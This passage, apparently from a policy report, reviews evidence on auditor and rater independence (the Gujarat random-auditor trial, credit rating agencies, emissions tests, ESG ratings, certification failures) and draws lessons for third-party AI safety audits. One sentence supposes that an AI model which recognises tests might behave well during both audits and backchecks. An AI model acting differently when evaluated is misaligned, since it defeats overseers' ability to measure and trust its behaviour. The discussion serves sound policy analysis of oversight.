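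CAG looked mainly at large units such as power stations and refineries and did not say whether the mismatched readings favoured the plants, so its findings do not replicate the trial. They suggest neglect more than bribery. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, while the number of plants the board supervised kept growing, and auditors have little reason to be careful if nobody reads their reports.

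Other parts of India have copied random assignment. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) excuses some moderately polluting plants from routine inspection if they submit an audit by a randomly chosen auditor. These audits replace a government check, whereas Gujarat's trial added one in the form of backchecks. National rules issued in August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

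### Bias in auditors who mean to be honest

In the economic models, a rater knows the truth and decides whether to lie. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a conflict of interest also changes what people believe.

The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a gap that would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the employer made no difference. No money depended on the answers. The participants also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor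 independence and bias".

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

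Some agents earned a fixed fee, others a share of the client's gains, and others the chance of future business. How agents were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates, but with only 56 agents, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. A third experiment, with 112 new participants and fixed fees for every agent, again found a gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Letting agents get to know their clients did not significantly widen the gap.

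*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which it calls "moral seduction." If so, threatening auditors with punishment will do less than the economic models predict, because auditors who believe they are honest see no reason to change their behavior.

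However, the agents in the second and third experiments had just helped one side to bargain, which an auditor is not supposed to do. The first experiment is closer to real auditing, and its effect was modest. The Gujarat experiment also showed that changing the terms of the work can greatly improve reports, at least when the job is to record a measurement. The laboratory results matter more for judgements with no clear right answer, such as whether a developer's evidence supports a claim of "very low" risk. Random assignment and a flat fee might leave some bias in such judgements if the auditor still thinks of the developer as a client.

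### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system already had qualifications, recertification, rotation and the threat of being struck off. A licensing scheme for AI auditors could include all four and still produce false reports if developers chose their auditors and nobody checked the work. The trial also suggests that existing evaluators could become more accurate under better terms. It is the best experimental support for proposals to pool payments and assign AI auditors at random.

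But random assignment achieves little if an AI developer can turn the auditor away, and Gujarat's regulator had powers over factories that perhaps no one has over AI developers. The law required the audits, and the regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off. Even then, about three in ten plants in the trial filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them.

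Backchecks also depend on whether a second inspector can measure the same thing as the first. This was feasible in Gujarat, which had legal limits, standard instruments and plants that changed little in ten days. An AI developer may update its model between two tests, and evaluators often disagree about how to measure a danger. It is also harder to surprise an AI model. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which an unannounced backcheck could expose, but a model that recognises tests might behave well in both the audit and the backcheck.

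Backchecks would also work less well for AI audits because there are few developers. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has about a 4% chance of escaping every check, while one who falsifies three has a 51% chance. The researchers in Gujarat also had 1,118 pairs of readings to compare, enough to tell a pattern of lying from ordinary error. A few AI audits a year would provide much less to compare, unless each contained many reproducible results.

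Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. There are so few AI audits that a regulator could backcheck all of them, but it would need a second team with no stake in the first team's result. In Gujarat, that team came from engineering colleges, but AI evaluation has few specialists, and many of them may hope to work with the same developers.

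## Large-sample studies of payment, competition and accuracy in other rating markets

Bond ratings, car inspections and factory audits produce thousands or millions of records, so economists can look for bias across a whole market. The researchers in Gujarat assigned raters at random, but in these markets companies chose their raters and raters chose where to do business. A difference between two sets of grades may therefore reflect something other than payment or competition.

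### When issuers began to pay

Bond rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, Moody's depended on fees from issuers while S&P still depended on fees from investors.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's grades with Moody's grades for the same bonds. While investors were still paying S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was confined to bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had most to gain by grading generously. The comparison also rules out a change in the economy as the cause, since that would have affected both agencies.

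The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers one switch by one agency, so anything else S&P changed around 1974 could have contributed to the higher grades. Higher grades are also not necessarily less accurate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that agencies consider an issuer's confidential information only if the issuer pays them. S&P may therefore have given lower grades before 1974 because it had less information. There is some evidence for this, since agencies became relatively better at predicting default once issuers were paying them.

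If that is right, the issuer's fee bought access as well as leniency. AI evaluators can sometimes get access without a fee, as METR does.

### Raters that investors pay

Investors can also want high grades. Insurers can hold less capital against a bond with a high grade, so a generous rating lets them buy riskier bonds, which pay more interest, without having to hold extra capital. Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by investors, supplies ratings that insurance regulators accept for this purpose. Oxford Business Law Blog's *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones gives more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that the pattern is stronger among bonds that insurers typically buy. Some of the higher-yielding bonds may have been safer than their prices implied, but that would not obviously explain why the pattern is stronger among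 the bonds insurers buy.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment that found a similar bias, with participants' ratings leaning towards their investor client's position in the company. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, which fits Bolton and colleagues' prediction that trusting readers make it worthwhile to inflate ratings.

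Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. They found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and either equally accurate or less accurate. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, it can't separate the effect of the payment model from the quality of that agency's staff and methods.

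Changing who pays can therefore change an agency's behaviour, but it doesn't make every agency paid one way better than every agency paid the other way. An AI evaluator funded by insurers or large customers would lose one motive for leniency but might gain another, especially if those customers had already built their business on the model it was rating.

### What a rival paid by investors did to S&P

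Egan-Jones may have been more useful as a check on S&P than as a replacement for it. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterward, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk, and its rating changes gave the market more information.

A plausible reason is that readers could now compare S&P's grade with one the issuer had not paid for. This raises d, the chance that outsiders expose a false report, in the earlier threshold for honesty. Investors paid Egan-Jones, so issuers could not punish S&P by taking their business there. As a result, q, the chance of losing a client over an honest report, stayed about the same.

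The comparison has two weaknesses. Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, and may have started covering some of them just as investors in general were becoming more interested in them. Its coverage also seems to have changed what companies disclosed. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began rating their companies, particularly where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P might therefore have become more accurate because it had better information, even if it was no more honest than before.

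Anyone copying this arrangement would need the second rater to publish grades that readers can compare if it works by exposing the first rater. If it instead works by drawing out bad news, it could help even when nobody looks at its grades.

### A third agency that issuers pay

Fitch competed with S&P and Moody's for the same issuers' fees. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, helped by a merger and two acquisitions. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 30% to 36% in finance and insurance. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to study how S&P and Moody's behaved where Fitch became a serious competitor.

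Companies' bond grades rose as Fitch's market share grew. These grades run from AAA down to D, for default, in small steps called notches. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical amount of variation, about one company in five gained a notch. The figure fell to one in nine after allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their accounts. Companies with more debt, which depend most on a good grade, gained more.

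Grades also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years in which Fitch had about 13% of the ratings with those in which it had about 31%. The link between a bond's grade and the return investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was larger. The link between grades and defaults weakened even more. Where Fitch's share was small, companies graded below "investment grade", the cutoff that many investors and regulators use, were 7.7 times as likely to be in default three years later as companies above it, compared with 2.2 times where its share was large.

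That last comparison probably overstates the damage. It does not control for year or industry, and its published coefficients imply that as Fitch grew, the default rate of lower-graded companies fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%, while the rate for investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Rating inflation alone should have raised both rates, because a company wrongly promoted to investment grade would usually be one of the safest in the group it left and one of the riskiest in the group it joined. Something else must have lowered defaults among the weaker companies. Fitch may have been larger in calmer years, for example.

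With controls for year, industry and company accounts, the ability of grades to predict default still falls by almost two-thirds. But the data contain fewer than 200 defaults, and the result is only weakly significant in the most demanding version of the test. Rare failures make it hard to measure how good the ratings are, even with thousands of rated companies.

Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for credit, so Fitch was not just growing in industries that were doing well. Accounting figures predicted default equally well where Fitch's share was large, so Fitch had not shifted toward companies that were unusually hard to judge. Rating shopping is also an unlikely cause. S&P and Moody's publish ratings of nearly every American corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer that added a Fitch rating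 could not hide the other two.

They conclude that competition probably weakened the value of a reputation, the restraint on lying in the model by Bolton and colleagues.

This conclusion is still disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the comparison with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of grades. If Fitch grew in industries whose credit was improving in ways the accounts did not show, grades would have risen there without any inflation. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share. That method gave larger effects, but they warned against relying on the size of those estimates.

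Using data from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a fourth agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. The number of raters in a market is evidently not enough to predict how established raters will respond to a new one.

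### Car tests at a fixed price

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Most of them also sell repairs, which are worth far more than the test. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, this is about one extra pass for every 80 failures. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

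The average effect is small, but its pattern is consistent with facilities being lenient to please customers. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when more facilities operated nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

The best evidence comes from a testing rule that was stricter for newer cars. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's memory. Erasing it also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could be tested with two indicators not ready, but cars from 2001 onwards were allowed only one, which made faults harder to hide this way. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25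 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If garages in busy areas simply had customers who looked after their cars better, the newer cars should have shown the effect too.

Modestly tightening the procedure therefore seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, even though the garages had as many rivals as before. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to fix in advance how many attempts a model gets, which safeguards are on and what counts as a failure.

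Bennett and colleagues also describe leniency as a way for new garages to enter the market, but their estimates support a narrower claim. New garages responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones, although their pass rate was about one percentage point lower where neither had rivals. On these figures, a new garage would need more than four rivals within 0.2 miles to be more lenient than an established garage with the same number of rivals, and the average facility had 1.6.

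The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Some leniency persisted despite this level of supervision, which AI evaluators do not face. A small bias can also do significant harm if it benefits the worst cases. The dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions, and Bennett and colleagues estimate very roughly that the 39,000 extra passes added as much pollution as a million more cars would.

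The study does not prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, because garages choose where to locate. Garages near each other might also share tips on how to cheat, although that would not explain why competition made so little difference for luxury cars.

### Auditors who know the factory

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before and when the factory paid for the audit. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations.

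The records include what auditors reported but no second inspection to show what they missed. A low count of violations could mean a lax auditor or a well-run factory, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay. The main advantage of Gujarat's backchecks is that they measured the same chimneys again, which helps separate lax auditing from real differences between plants.

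Still, the result on returning auditors suggests a drawback of the longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues proposed. An evaluator embedded in a developer for months would learn a great deal, but would also get to know the staff and might come to share their view of what is normal. A regulator could keep some of the benefit by leaving part of a team in place and replacing the rest each year, so that some evaluators are always new to the company. Short and colleagues' results on training and experience suggest that the replacements would need to know the work well.

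### Ratings that lenders require

A rater's leniency matters most when a rule requires companies to have a certain grade to do business. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy many American mortgages from banks, require a home's insurer to have a minimum rating from a rater they accept. One of those raters is Demotech, which specialises in smaller insurers.

Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva examined Demotech's role in Florida in *When Insurers Exit* (2023). As large insurers withdrew from areas exposed to hurricanes, smaller and financially weaker ones replaced them, many with Demotech ratings. The researchers estimated that, under a traditional rater's methods, many of these Demotech-rated insurers would have fallen below the minimum grade that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require. Demotech's more generous grades thus kept mortgages available in risky areas, and left more of the risk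 with homeowners and the two mortgage companies.

The reconstructed grades are the weak point, because a traditional rater uses judgement and confidential information as well as published accounts, and nobody can be sure what grade it would have given. Demotech might also understand small regional insurers better than larger raters do. But the case resembles the model by Opp and colleagues, in which a rating is valuable because it satisfies a rule, whatever it reveals about risk. Homeowners need a policy their lender will accept, and few are likely to study the rating's methods.

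A new rater apparently had the opposite effect earlier in the same industry. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found ratings of insurers became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, the established rater. The finding depends on a particular model of what the grades should have been. Still, a new rater can offer strong insurers a way to stand out or weak ones a way to qualify. A rule that accepts both raters' grades as equivalent makes helping weak insurers qualify more profitable.

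Governments that license several AI auditors would face the same choice. If all auditors' certificates have equal legal standing, a developer has little reason to pay for a more demanding auditor. The government would have to compare the auditors' standards itself, for example by periodically having each assess the same model.

### Who asks for a seal

In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, Edelman (2011) compared websites carrying a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, with sites that had none. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judging by safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. The theory of unravelling predicts the opposite, that good companies will be the keenest to prove their quality.

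The seal was easy to get because TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants were trustworthy. An unknown site with something to hide may gain more from such a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. When the check is too weak to keep dishonest sites out, they have more reason to apply than honest ones do, and the seal becomes a sign that a site is less trustworthy. By contrast, Edelman found that sites with the Better Business Bureau's stricter seal were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

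TRUSTe's seal mainly covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor measured a broader range of dangers, so a site might have deserved its seal and still been unsafe. The comparison also shows which sites had a seal, but not that certification made any of them behave worse. Both points would apply to a safety badge for AI models. Customers could easily read a certificate about a developer's data protection as a judgment of how dangerous its models are, and the developers with the weakest reputations might want the badge most.

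### Raters who measure different things

Ratings can diverge widely even when the rated companies don't pay for them. ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance conduct, are sold mainly to investors rather than to the companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters. The correlation between any two raters' scores (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

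If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two raters will place a company in the same half of the ranking about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By contrast, S&P's and Moody's bond grades tend to be close.

Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' several hundred indicators into common categories and traced the disagreement to three sources:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share of the disagreement |
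|---|---|---|
| Scope | One rater counts political lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count it, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |
| Measurement | Both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits | 56% |

They also found that a rater with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in every category.

Agreeing on what an AI safety rating should cover, and how much each part should count, might therefore remove less than half of the disagreement. Evaluators who all agree to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons could still get different results if one asks it exam questions and another watches novices use it in a laboratory. The exact percentages come from one set of ESG raters and would not carry over to AI. The study also doesn't show which rater was right, because there is no agreed measure of a company's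 true ESG quality. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the raters were right, since they can share a mistake.

Disagreement this large also lets companies gain a lot from rating shopping. If six honest raters' scores correlate at 0.54 and a perfectly average company publishes only its best score, that score would, on average, place it at about the 80th percentile.

### Why one rival lowered accuracy and another raised it

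| Study | What changed or differed | What happened to the ratings | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | S&P began charging issuers | Grades rose to Moody's level | Paying issuers may also have shared more information |
| Xia | Investor-paid Egan-Jones began covering a company | S&P's grades followed risk more closely | Companies also disclosed more bad news |
| Becker and Milbourn | Issuer-paid Fitch gained market share | Grades rose and predicted default less well | Fitch may have grown where credit was improving |
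| Bennett and colleagues | A garage had more rivals nearby | Slightly more cars passed | Garages chose their locations |
| Short and colleagues | The auditor was returning, or the factory paid | Auditors reported fewer violations | No second inspection |
| Sastry and colleagues | Florida insurers used Demotech | Many met a standard they would otherwise have missed | Researchers had to estimate the alternative grades |
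| Edelman | Websites chose to buy a privacy seal | Sites with the seal were less trustworthy | The seal and the safety test covered different things |
| Berg and colleagues | Six ESG raters scored the same companies | Scores often disagreed | No agreed true score |

More competition went with worse ratings in Fitch's case and better ratings in Egan-Jones's. The most likely explanation is that the two rivals competed for different customers. Fitch gave issuers another agency to hire, which raised q in the threshold for honesty. If an auditor has five clients and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest rises from 10% to 16%. Egan-Jones raised d instead, because it gave investors a second opinion without giving issuers an alternative.

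The speed of feedback may also affect whether competition improves accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Institutional investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' forecasts are proved right or wrong within months. Many bonds, however, get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they mature. An AI evaluator that forecasts how a model will perform on next month's tests is in a similar position to the stock analyst. One that estimates the chance of a catastrophe is closer to the bond rater, though its estimate is even less likely to be clearly proved right or wrong.

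These studies cannot distinguish the two explanations from each other or from the effect of the rival's size. Egan-Jones was a small outsider, whereas Fitch grew to take a third of the market. A large investor-paid agency might have cut S&P's profits enough that it cared less about its reputation, and a small issuer-paid one might have done no harm. The studies also measured accuracy differently, one by how responsive ratings were to credit risk and the other by defaults, yields and the level of grades.

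A user-funded AI evaluator would also have trouble getting evidence. Egan-Jones could challenge S&P's grades without the issuer's cooperation because a rater can judge corporate bonds from public accounts alone. AI developers publish much less about their models, so an evaluator that could test only the released version might be unable to contradict a rival's report based on confidential evidence. To challenge such reports as Egan-Jones challenged S&P's grades, it would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

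## How other rating and certification industries lasted or failed

The histories of rating industries show who first wanted a rating, who came to pay for it, what went badly wrong, and what kept the industry going or ended it. Some of these industries are more than a century old and have made several serious mistakes. Studies of bond ratings, car tests and factory audits usually cover too few years to show whether an industry can survive its worst mistakes.

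### Credit rating agencies

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railway bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch were also publishing ratings by 1924. American companies did not yet have to publish standardised accounts, and White concludes in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that the manuals met a real demand. Investors bought them for about two decades before regulators took an interest.

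Thousands of American banks failed in the late 1920s and early 1930s. In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, so banks could no longer choose whose advice to follow on which bonds were safe enough to buy. State insurance regulators and federal pension regulators later tied their rules to the same few rating agencies. In White's account, regulators handed their safety judgements to private companies and gave those companies' opinions the force of law.

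The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried that a bogus firm could exploit such rules by selling AAA grades to anyone who paid. In 1975 it created an official category of "nationally recognized" agencies, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It admitted only four more over the next 25 years and never published its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the seven to the original three. Agencies outside the category struggled to interest investors, so issuers had little reason to pay for their grades.

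White writes that nobody has definitively established why the agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s. Photocopiers were spreading, so investors could copy a friend's manual instead of buying one. The Penn Central railway's bankruptcy in 1970 had also shocked the bond market, which may have made issuers more willing to pay for reassurance. By then, an issuer also needed a good rating to sell its bonds to banks, whatever investors thought of the agencies.

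The agencies' biggest failure was in rating bonds backed by risky American mortgages, which issuers could not have sold so widely without good ratings. House prices began to fall in 2006, borrowers defaulted and the bonds collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official investigation, blamed the agencies for helping to set off the recession (Carrier Management, 2013). S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. S&P's settlement equals about five months of its 2023 ratings revenue, and Moody's equals less than four months of its own.

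The three agencies kept almost all of their market. They had issued 98.8% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2007, 96.5% at the end of 2012 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to Carrier Management and a staff report by the SEC (2025). In Britain they had about 92% of the market in 2024, and issuers pay all three, as the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* records. (The FCA is Britain's financial regulator.)

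The American figures somewhat overstate the three agencies' dominance, because government bonds make up 77% of the ratings counted and smaller agencies rate few of them. Excluding government bonds, the three had about 79% of ratings in 2023. In asset-backed securities, the category that includes mortgage bonds, they had 67%, though one competitor, DBRS, gained part of its share by moving existing ratings into that category.

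### What happened when the law relied on ratings less

White argued that regulators should stop relying on ratings, so that banks and other investors could choose their own sources of advice and new raters could enter the market. Congress partly agreed, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. The three agencies' share fell by only a few percentage points afterwards, which suggests that legal reliance alone had not kept them dominant.

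The test is imperfect because much of the reliance on ratings survived. The Progressive Policy Institute notes that the Federal Reserve's rules for buying corporate bonds during the pandemic referred to the major agencies' ratings. Investors' own rules can also favour those agencies. The newsletter Open Banker reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only the three big agencies' ratings in several of its investment programmes. A smaller agency could lose that business even if its ratings were more accurate.

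State insurance regulators also still rely on ratings. They accept ratings from any agency registered with the SEC and have had no other criteria, but the law does not let the SEC regulate the substance of ratings. The SEC's staff report says users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves. In 2024, the regulators' association warned that its system might produce "blind reliance" and adopted a process for challenging individual ratings.

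The SEC inspects credit rating agencies' procedures. In its 2024 examinations, its staff found that an analyst at one of the three large agencies had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency had reported this itself and dismissed the analyst. For about five years, a medium-sized agency had failed to apply all the required methods when rating one borrower. Inspections like these can catch conflicts of interest and carelessness, but an agency could pass every one and still give bad ratings.

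Rules meant to keep raters independent can also burden small ones. The SEC bars an agency from rating a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026, it refused the small agency Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after one client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). Egan-Jones (2026) replied that the refusal would stifle competition and that its conflicts of interest were milder because investors provide most of its business. In August, the SEC also declined to recognise its ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026) attributes that decision to inaccurate information in the application.

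An AI evaluator funded by fees would need at least 11 clients to meet a 10% limit on the share of revenue from any one client. There are too few frontier developers for that, so it would need other kinds of work.

### Company auditing

Shareholders and lenders wanted audits because they could not watch what managers did with their money. Most large companies on the New York Stock Exchange bought audits before federal laws of 1933 and 1934 required them. The audited company paid from the start, and its managers usually chose the auditor.

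Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The Justice Department charged Andersen in March 2002 with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients had been leaving for months, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but this came too late to save the audit business.

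Arthur Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence that reputation disciplines auditors than people often claim. The firm faced a criminal charge as well as angry clients, and the charge was about shredded documents, not the quality of its audits. We can't know how many clients would have stayed if the firm had not been charged.

Andersen's public clients still had to have audits, and most moved to the four remaining large firms. Congress then increased demand for audit work with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which required auditors of larger companies to examine financial controls as well as accounts. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects auditors and draws most of its funding from a levy on public companies.

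The market survived, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure overstates the rate across all audits, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. Accounts can also be correct even when the audit was poor. Still, the figure suggests that careful work was not routine even after two decades of inspection.

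The board's inspections, like the backchecks in Gujarat, work best when auditors don't know in advance which of their work will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff prepared for inspections by obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, some of them through people KPMG had hired from the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Underwriters Laboratories

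Fire insurers were the first to want independent tests of electrical goods. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Because the insurers paid for fire damage, they lost money if the laboratory passed dangerous equipment.

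Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying for tests of their own products. They had an incentive to do so because insurers favoured listed products and local electrical codes increasingly called for them. American workplace safety rules also named UL as an approved tester, until the government opened that work to competing laboratories in 1988. UL remains large, and its commercial arm sold shares to the public in 2024.

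UL has made mistakes, but none has threatened its existence. In 1980 Reliance Electric disclosed that Federal Pacific Electric, a circuit breaker maker it had recently acquired, had obtained UL approval through deceptive practices. A breaker that fails to trip can lead to a house fire. UL's independence did not protect against this deception, because Federal Pacific had cheated on the test.

UL could survive the episode partly because it had thousands of other clients. Another laboratory can also check a breaker's performance by running the same test, and UL inspects factories without warning to see whether current products match the one it approved. In terms of the earlier threshold for honesty, UL has a very large n, and a faulty test result is easier to expose than a faulty opinion about a rare risk.

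### Ship classification societies

Marine insurers at Lloyd's Coffee House in London formed a society in 1760 to grade the condition of ships, and its earliest surviving register dates from 1764. Subscribers paid for the register and used it to decide which ships to insure and at what price.

Shipowners disliked the grades. In 1799, after a rule change favoured ships built on the Thames, they started their own register. The two registers competed for more than 30 years until both were close to bankruptcy. In 1834 they merged into what is now Lloyd's Register, with merchants, shipowners and insurers represented on its governing committee. The new society charged shipowners for surveys. This case shows that a rating business can run out of money if too few of its readers pay and a competitor divides the market, even when those readers bear large losses.

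Today a shipowner chooses and pays a classification society. Insurers usually require a ship to have a valid class, and many governments let the societies carry out official safety inspections. The arrangement has outlasted some notorious wrecks. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA. French courts convicted RINA, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the Spanish government sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the ship, but lost.

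Ship classification societies also face more outside checks than bond raters do. Government inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain dangerous ones, and European authorities publish how often ships classed by each society are detained. Owners, insurers and governments can therefore compare societies and see which ones pass too many bad ships. The insurance associations that cover shipowners' liabilities often send their own surveyors too, which suggests that they do not consider a class certificate sufficient.

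### Certificates that missed the danger

European law requires an approved private body to certify high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

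TÜV Rheinland's staff visited PIP repeatedly over about a decade and always announced their visits. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had ordered evidence hidden before they came. A patient's lawyers later argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, because PIP had not bought enough approved gel for the implants it sold. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine such records, test devices or arrive unannounced, unless something suggested a problem. French appeal courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

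TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, but inspections that depend on a company's honesty are of little use against fraud. EU rules now require unannounced visits at least once every five years. Certification continued because manufacturers still needed a certificate to sell in Europe.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments require AI developers to hire private regulators. They see credit rating before 2008 as a warning and private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful example. The PIP case does not refute their proposal, but it shows that government approval of a certifier is not enough if the certifier's duties are weak.

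Factory certificates have less legal backing, since demand for them comes mainly from clothing brands. In August 2012 RINA, which had also certified the *Erika*, certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met labour and safety standards. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson connected with extortion, which no auditor could have predicted. But the same exits would have trapped workers in an accidental fire, and checking escape routes is a basic part of a safety audit, so the certificate still failed by implying that the building was safe.

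The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories inside it for buyers' labour schemes, but those schemes did not cover the building's structure. Buyers could have received honest audits and still learned nothing from them about the danger that killed the workers.

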